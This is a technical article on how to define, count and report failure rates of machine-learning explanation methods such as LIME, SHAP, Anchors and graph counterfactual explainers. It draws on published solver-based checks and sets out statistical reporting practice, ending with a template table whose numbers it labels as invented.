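Some runs of an explanation method crash or reach a time limit, although study plans usually assume that every run returns an explanation to score. Other runs return wrong explanations. "Failure rate" can refer to any of these events, so a rate of 10 per cent means little unless the report also states what counted as a failure and how many runs were attempted.

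### Five events that count as failures

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) counts an explanation as successful only if the model predicts correctly, the explainer is faithful and meets the user's needs, and the user understands the result. This definition is useful for judging a whole system but too broad for comparing explainers, which requires counting more specific failures. For example, it would count LIME's explanation of the misclassified husky as a failure because the prediction was wrong, even though LIME correctly highlighted the snow.

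| Event | How to detect it | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The run crashes, reaches the time limit or finds nothing | All attempts |
| Broken constraint | The explanation violates a stated condition, such as a maximum number of features | Explanations returned |
| Proved wrong | A counterexample or a known answer contradicts the explanation | Explanations that the check could decide |
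| Changed on rerun | Two runs differ by more than a stated threshold | Instances with at least two successful runs |
| Misled user | A user draws a false conclusion | Explanations shown to users |

The denominators differ because most of these checks can only be run on instances that have an explanation. An explainer that returns nothing for difficult instances has fewer chances to be wrong, so a low error rate means little unless it is reported with the share of instances that have no explanation.

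The events also have different consequences, which a combined failure rate would hide. If a lender's explainer returns nothing for 8 per cent of rejected applicants, staff will notice and can write those reasons themselves. If it returns wrong reasons for 8 per cent, the applicants will receive them.

Even a correct explanation can mislead its user, for example when business researchers read SHAP values as facts about customers. Measuring how often this happens requires a study with real users.

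### When a disagreement proves an error

Bove and colleagues list conflicting explanations from different explainers as a type of failure, although they expect LIME and SHAP to differ even when both are faithful. Counting every disagreement as a failure would therefore include some faithful explanations. The count also wouldn't show which explainer had failed.

Some claims, however, cannot both be true. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the smaller of income and savings and approves any score of at least 1. For an applicant with income 1 and savings 3, one explainer produces the claim that an income of 1 guarantees approval regardless of savings. Another produces the claim that lowering savings to 0 leads to rejection. Querying the model with income 1 and savings 0 confirms the second claim and refutes the first.

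The same reasoning works for any model. A set of features that guarantees the prediction must share at least one feature with every set of features whose change can reverse it. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses this relation to list explanations of both kinds. Comparative studies can also use the relation to test explainers, since a confirmed counterfactual from one explainer can refute another's rule without further queries to the model.

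### Checking a guarantee with a solver

Counterfactuals refute only the false guarantees they happen to conflict with. An exact check covers every possible input. A set of features $S$ guarantees the prediction for an instance $v$ if

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v).$$

Trying every input quickly becomes impractical. With 20 yes-or-no features, a rule that fixes three of them leaves 2¹⁷ = 131,072 inputs to test. Researchers therefore translate the model into logical and arithmetic constraints, then add constraints that fix the features in $S$ and require the prediction to change. They give these to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the constraints. The solver either finds such an input, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

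Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, illustrate this with a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. Each class has one tree that tests a single feature and returns a score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this prediction with the rule that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model never uses two of the features in the rule, hair and teeth.

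The solver produced a longer rule: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. The only other feature the model tests is whether the animal is venomous. The reptile score is 0.029 if it is and −0.0445 if it is not. When the six conditions hold, every other class scores below −0.053, so the model always predicts "reptile".

The algorithm finds such a rule by starting from the full instance and removing one feature at a time. It puts a feature back only if the remaining features no longer guarantee the prediction. The resulting rule contains no superfluous feature, though removing features in a different order may give a different rule.

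### How often LIME and Anchors fail the check

Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five datasets and checked the explanations of every distinct instance. They call an explanation optimistic if its features do not guarantee the prediction, pessimistic if its features guarantee the prediction but some are unnecessary, and realistic if its features guarantee the prediction and all are necessary. Only optimistic explanations are wrong as guarantees. The table gives rates as percentages. Adult is a census dataset for predicting income, Lending is about loans that may not be repaid, and Recidivism is about people released from prison.

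| Dataset | Instances | LIME optimistic | LIME pessimistic | LIME realistic | Anchors optimistic | Anchors pessimistic | Anchors realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 61.3 | 7.9 | 30.8 | 80.5 | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0 | 0.4 | 75.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 71.9 | 20.6 | 7.5 | 84.4 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
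| German Credit | 1,000 | 85.3 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The share of Anchors rules that failed ranged from 3 to 99.7 per cent, so no single figure describes the method. LIME failed less often on four of the five datasets, but it had an advantage. The user must set the number of features LIME shows, and Ignatiev and colleagues used the size of a minimal guarantee that their solver had already found. Anchors sets the length of its own rules, which averaged 2.2 features on German Credit, compared with 9.0 for the solver's corrected versions. The shortest guarantee the solver returned for any applicant had three features, so a rule with one or two had practically no chance of passing.

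The check took under 0.2 seconds per explanation on four datasets and 1.3 seconds on German Credit. Finding the shortest possible guarantee was much slower, taking about a minute per applicant on German Credit. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, acknowledges that the best-known limitation of such exact methods is that they do not scale well to complex models.

If a solver runs out of time, it has neither confirmed nor refuted the explanation, which must be reported as undecided. Suppose a solver checks 825 explanations, proves 490 correct, refutes 210 and times out on 125. The error rate is 30 per cent among the 700 decided cases. Among all 825, it is between 25 per cent, if every undecided explanation is correct, and 41 per cent, if none is.

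### Excluding impossible inputs

A counterexample may describe a person who could not exist. In the census data, every husband is married, but a solver that treats the features as independent can produce an unmarried husband as a counterexample to an explanation.

Yu and colleagues addressed this by extracting if-then rules from the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". They kept only rules without exceptions in the training data and barred the solver from using inputs that broke them. They made their 62 datasets from 24 originals by cutting numerical features into four, five or six intervals, so the 62 provide far less independent evidence than separate datasets would. The models were decision lists (chains of if-then rules), boosted trees and binarised neural networks, whose weights take only two values. The table shows the average percentage of explanations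 that passed the check.

| Explainer | Lists, all inputs | Trees, all inputs | Networks, all inputs | Lists, allowed inputs | Trees, allowed inputs | Networks, allowed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6 | 38 | 8 | 31 | 61 | 48 |
| SHAP | 49 | 73 | 59 | 92 | 94 | 95 |
| Anchors | 24 | 14 | 7 | 74 | 73 | 70 |

Excluding impossible inputs raised every average in the table, and SHAP's correctness then exceeded 80 per cent on most datasets. Impossible inputs therefore caused many of the failures, so the 2019 rates, which include them, probably overstate how often explanations fail on realistic cases. However, more than a quarter of the Anchors rules still failed.

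The higher percentages may overstate how often the explanations are correct. Each extracted rule held for about 99 per cent of unseen instances, but the average dataset had nearly 2,000 rules. If each rule is wrong for 1 per cent of instances, a real instance breaks about 20 rules on average. The errors may be concentrated in a few instances or datasets, but the rules could still exclude some real people along with the impossible ones, and any counterexamples among those real people would not be counted.

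SHAP also benefited from longer lists of features. LIME and SHAP give every feature a score, so Yu and colleagues took the features whose scores had the sign that supported the prediction as the set claimed to guarantee it. A list of all the features would always pass. Most of the explanations that passed contained superfluous features, so correctness needs to be reported alongside explanation length.

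Excluding impossible inputs also changes what counts as a successful counterfactual. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a separated man's relationship is recorded as "not in family". Changing his status to "married" reverses the prediction but contradicts the relationship field, so a consistent counterfactual has to change both. For boosted trees on Adult, the smallest counterfactual changed an average of 1.1 features without the rules and 2.1 with them. A study that limits counterfactuals to one feature would therefore have many more failures if it required consistent records.

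### What LIME, SHAP and Anchors actually promise

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are not designed to ensure that the highest-scoring features guarantee the prediction. Integrated Gradients correctly assigns all the credit to the loan applicant's income under its own definition, but "income guarantees approval" is still false. The researcher introduced that error by interpreting the attribution as a guarantee.

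The failure rate can also depend on how LIME's output is converted into a set of features. The 2019 test used the same number of features as a minimal guarantee, while the 2022 test used every feature whose sign supported the prediction, so the two tested different interpretations of LIME.

Marques-Silva argues that Shapley values mislead people about which features are important and gives examples with a few yes-or-no features. In one, the model returns 0 for the input (0, 0, 1, 1). Fixing either of two minimal sets of features guarantees this output: the first and second, or the second and fourth. The Shapley values of the four features are −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0, so the third feature, which is in neither set, gets a larger value than the fourth, which is in one of them.

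This shows that a Shapley value is a poor measure of whether a guarantee needs a feature, not that the value is wrong. The fourth feature gets zero because learning its value raises the expected output in some orders and lowers it equally in others, and Shapley values are meant to average these changes. A study that applies the exact check to LIME or SHAP should therefore label the result "top features do not guarantee the prediction" instead of "explanation wrong". The result is still useful because many people read a short list of top features as the reasons that determined the prediction.

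The objection is weaker for Anchors, which does return rules. But an anchor only has to hold with high probability, typically 95 per cent, for altered copies of the instance. An exact check rejects a rule with one exception among 131,072 inputs just as it rejects a rule that is wrong half the time. Reporting the share of realistic inputs that break each rule, along with the result of the exact check, would distinguish these cases.

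### Conflicting rules in four model families

A more recent check looks for pairs of rules that predict different outcomes but can both apply to the same input. At least one rule in each such pair does not guarantee its prediction. A solver can find these pairs from the rules alone, without translating the model, so the check works for any kind of model.

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, applied it to Anchors rules for the validation data of three datasets. The table shows the percentage of pairs of rules with different predictions that could apply to the same input.

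| Model | Recidivism | Lending | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.31 | 2.47 | 4.03 |
| Random forest | 0.25 | 1.18 | 3.27 |
| Logistic regression | 7.81 | 9.38 | 7.86 |
| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.07 | 3.61 |

Conflicts occurred in all twelve combinations, and logistic regression had the most on every dataset. Siala and colleagues suggest that Anchors works better on more accurate models, since the least accurate ones tended to have the most conflicts. With only three datasets, the pattern could also be due to something about logistic regression other than its accuracy.

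The percentages are rates per pair of rules, so they do not show how many rules are wrong. For the random forest on Recidivism, 0.25 per cent means 65 conflicting pairs among 321 rules. These could all come from one wrong rule that conflicts with 65 others, or from at least 65 wrong rules if no rule appears in more than one pair.

A rule can also be wrong without conflicting with another. In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues found that 99.4 per cent of Anchors rules for boosted trees on Recidivism failed the exact check. In the 2025 study, only 0.31 per cent of rule pairs on that dataset conflicted. Lending had the lowest failure rate in 2019 but about eight times as many conflicts as Recidivism in 2025. The two studies trained their models differently, but the gap is too large for the rate of conflicting pairs to replace an error rate. Conflicts are best used to find individual rules that need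 checking.

Some of the conflicts may involve people who could not exist, because Siala and colleagues excluded contradictions within one feature, such as a length that is both 17 and over 30, but not contradictions between features, such as an unmarried husband.

### Keeping every failed attempt

*MPGE* (Sarvmaili, 2026) shows how to record failures in enough detail to analyse them. The study explains neural networks that predict properties of molecules, such as whether they cause mutations. Each molecule is a graph, usually with atoms as points and bonds as the edges between them. To find a counterfactual, the method deletes edges until the predicted class changes. It can delete at most eight edges and, except in very small graphs, at most 35 per cent of the graph's edges.

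Each attempt has its own row, which lists the dataset, molecule, trained network, seeds, explainer and limits. Rows for failed attempts stay in the data and also list the running time and the condition that was not met. Three trained networks and three explainer seeds give nine attempts per molecule.

| Dataset | Molecules | Attempts | No counterfactual found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 1,692 | 32.4% |
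| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 39,033 | 36.3% |
| BBBP | 203 | 1,827 | 45.4% |
| COX2_MD | 303 | 2,727 | 94.5% |
| AIDS | 1,600 | 14,400 | 95.2% |

These rates apply to one search with one set of limits, so the remaining molecules may still have counterfactuals. Graphs in COX2_MD link every pair of atoms and have 335 edges on average, so the limit of eight deletions lets the search remove only about 2 per cent of them. On a sample of 24 molecules from that dataset, raising the limit to 32 increased the success rate from 10 to 24 per cent. On a similar sample from the AIDS dataset, the same change made no difference.

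The final step of the search can matter even more. Most of these explainers score each edge, then use the scores to choose which edges to delete. CF², a competing method, deletes edges according to a fixed cut-off. On a sample from BBBP, it found counterfactuals in 2.8 per cent of attempts. When Sarvmaili kept CF²'s scores but deleted edges in score order until the prediction changed, the success rate rose to 63.9 per cent, close to the 65.3 per cent of Sarvmaili's own method. A table that listed only CF²'s 97 per cent failure rate would give the impression that its scores were useless.

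The recorded failure reasons include the edit limit in their text, such as "no flip within 8 edits" or "no flip within 3 edits", so one kind of failure appears under several labels. On MUTAG, the most common label covers 173 of about 548 failures. Separate columns for the reason and the limit would make it easier to count all such failures together.

A zero failure rate is informative only if the explainer could have failed, and some criteria cannot produce failures. The same study also looks for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction, and it reports 100 per cent success on all five datasets. Sarvmaili points out that this is expected, because the full molecule is among the candidates and always preserves its own prediction.

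Stability scores have a similar problem when few attempts succeed. Counterfactuals for AIDS had an average overlap of 0.94 between seeds, the highest of the five datasets. But the score covers only molecules with at least two successful runs on the same network, and fewer than 5 per cent of attempts on AIDS succeeded.

Studies also need a rule for handling incomplete experiments. When runs on the AIDS dataset were unfinished, Sarvmaili excluded the whole incomplete part of the data, regardless of its results. Keeping only the finished attempts could have over-represented molecules that were quick to explain.

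### Pooled rates and dataset averages

Suppose an explainer fails on 1 per cent of 10,000 instances in one dataset and on 40 per cent of 100 instances in another. There are 100 + 40 = 140 failures in 10,100 attempts, so the pooled rate is 1.4 per cent, while the average of the two dataset rates is 20.5 per cent. The pooled rate is right for a company whose future cases will have the same 100-to-1 mix. The average gives each dataset equal weight, so it is more suitable for a claim about datasets in general. A user of the second dataset could not tell from either figure that the explainer fails on 40 per cent of instances there.

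The choice between pooling and averaging by dataset also affects published results. In the exact checks on the five datasets from 2019, LIME's share of optimistic explanations is 61 per cent when pooled and 67 per cent when averaged by dataset. For Anchors, it is 64 and 73 per cent. The gap between the two explainers therefore grows from about 4 points to 6 on the same data. Sarvmaili avoids the problem by not pooling across datasets.

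Pooling failure rates across easy and hard instances can reverse a comparison if the explainers are tested on different instances. Suppose explainer A fails on 2 per cent of 900 easy instances and 30 per cent of 100 hard ones, while B fails on 1 per cent of 100 easy instances and 25 per cent of 900 hard ones. B fails less often on both kinds, but its pooled failure rate is 22.6 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for A. Testing both explainers on the same instances prevents this.

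### Intervals for rare failures

If an explainer never fails in 200 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 1.5 per cent. With a failure rate of $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is 1.5 per cent for $n = 200$. Showing with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts without a single failure.

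When there are a few failures, the usual formula for an interval works badly. With three failures in 200 attempts, it gives −0.2 to 3.2 per cent, although a rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Three failures in 200 attempts give an interval of 0.5 to 4.3 per cent.

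Both formulas assume independent attempts. If the 200 attempts are ten reruns on each of 20 instances, and an explainer that fails on an instance fails every time, there are effectively only 20 attempts. With zero failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 14 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent.

An interval for new datasets must also reflect the differences between datasets. Sarvmaili's table covers 59,679 attempts, of which 53 per cent failed. If the attempts were all independent, the margin of error would be less than half a percentage point. But the five dataset rates average 61 per cent with a standard deviation of 31 points, so a t interval for the average runs from about 22 to 100 per cent. This calculation is rough because it uses only five datasets, but it shows that the study provides little basis for predicting the failure rate on a sixth.

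### What happens when a study drops failed runs

Leaving out failed runs makes an explainer look better if it tends to fail on difficult instances. Suppose explainer A averages 0.80 in quality on 80 easy instances and 0.40 on 20 hard ones, for an overall average of 0.72. Explainer B averages 0.78 on the easy instances and times out on all the hard ones. If the study drops the timeouts, B's average is 0.78, higher than A's, even though A did better on the instances they both explained.

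On the real-world dataset Mutagenicity, CF-GNNExplainer deleted an average of 1.29 edges per successful counterfactual, compared with 2.85 for Sarvmaili's method (fewer is better). But CF-GNNExplainer succeeded in only 2.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 63.7 per cent for Sarvmaili's method. On the 239 molecules for which both found counterfactuals, Sarvmaili's method deleted 0.13 fewer edges on average. CF-GNNExplainer had appeared better because it succeeded only where one or two deletions were enough. In Carmichael and Scheirer's study, LIME's apparent improvement on formulas with more features had the same cause.

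Leaving out timeouts can also lower the average running time. Siala and colleagues also searched rule-based models for superfluous conditions, with a limit of one hour per model. For one type of regression tree, 8 of 28 models reached the limit, and the other 20 averaged 879 seconds. Counting each timeout as an hour would raise the average to about 1,660 seconds, and the true average is probably higher because the unfinished searches would have taken longer.

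Comparing explainers on the instances they all completed is fairer than comparing separate averages, but it covers only the easier cases. When scores have fixed limits, a study can also report the best and worst possible averages. In the example, with quality scores from 0 to 1, B's average over all 100 instances would be 0.62 if its missing explanations scored 0 and 0.82 if they scored 1. A's 0.72 lies between them, so which explainer has the higher average quality depends on how the study scores missing explanations.

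Retries lower the failure rate, so every explainer should get the same number of tries, and the table should state that number. If each run fails independently with probability 0.3, allowing three tries reduces the failure rate to 2.7 per cent.

### Giving failed runs the last rank

Some comparisons give a failed run the last rank so that every explainer has a rank for every instance. This prevents an explainer from gaining by failing, but the penalty depends on how many explainers are in the study.

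Suppose B is the best of $k$ explainers whenever it succeeds and A is always second. When B fails, it drops to rank $k$ and A moves up to first. If B fails on a share $f$ of instances, its average rank is

$$(1-f) \times 1 + f \times k = 1 + (k-1)f,$$

and A's is $2 - f$. B loses its lead when $f$ exceeds $1/k$. With three explainers, B can fail on up to a third of instances and still be ahead. With seven, the limit is a seventh. Adding four weak explainers to the comparison can therefore move B from first place to second without changing any result for A or B.

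Ranking failures last also treats a missing explanation as worse than any wrong one. That may be reasonable if every applicant must receive a reason automatically. It is a poor choice if a person can take over when the explainer fails, because a wrong reason would then do more harm than a missing one. Since the right penalty depends on the use, researchers should choose it in advance and show whether the ranking changes when failures are left out. If several explainers fail on the same instance, each should receive the average of the last places.

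Combinations that cannot work, such as gradient methods on ordinary tree ensembles, should be reported in a separate "not applicable" column and excluded from the failure rate's denominator, rather than ranked last.

### A table for reporting failures

This table can serve as a template. The numbers are invented and describe one explainer that searches for counterfactuals for people a model has rejected. The study samples 500 people for each combination of dataset and model. People the model accepted need no counterfactual, so they are counted as not applicable. The column headings give each criterion and its threshold, and a failed attempt is counted under the first criterion it fails.

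| Dataset and model | Not applicable | Attempts | No output within 60 seconds | No reversal with up to 3 changes | Any impossible combination of values | Failed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, boosted trees | 300 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0–1.9% |
| Loans, neural network | 280 | 220 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 10.0% | 6.7–14.7% |
| Jobs, boosted trees | 100 | 400 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 5.0% | 3.3–7.6% |
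| Jobs, neural network | 120 | 380 | 30 | 60 | 24 | 30.0% | 25.6–34.8% |
| All attempts, pooled | 800 | 1,200 | 36 | 82 | 38 | 13.0% | None: only two datasets |
| Average of the four cells | | | | | | 11.3% | None: only two datasets |
| Worst cell: jobs, neural network | 120 | 380 | 30 | 60 | 24 | 30.0% | 25.6–34.8% |

The Wilson intervals apply to new people from the same dataset, with the model unchanged. The upper limit of 1.9 per cent in the first row is higher than the 1.5 per cent calculated for 200 attempts without a failure because the Wilson interval is two-sided. Explanations refuted by a solver, changes between reruns, and user errors have different denominators, so each needs its own table with the same layout.
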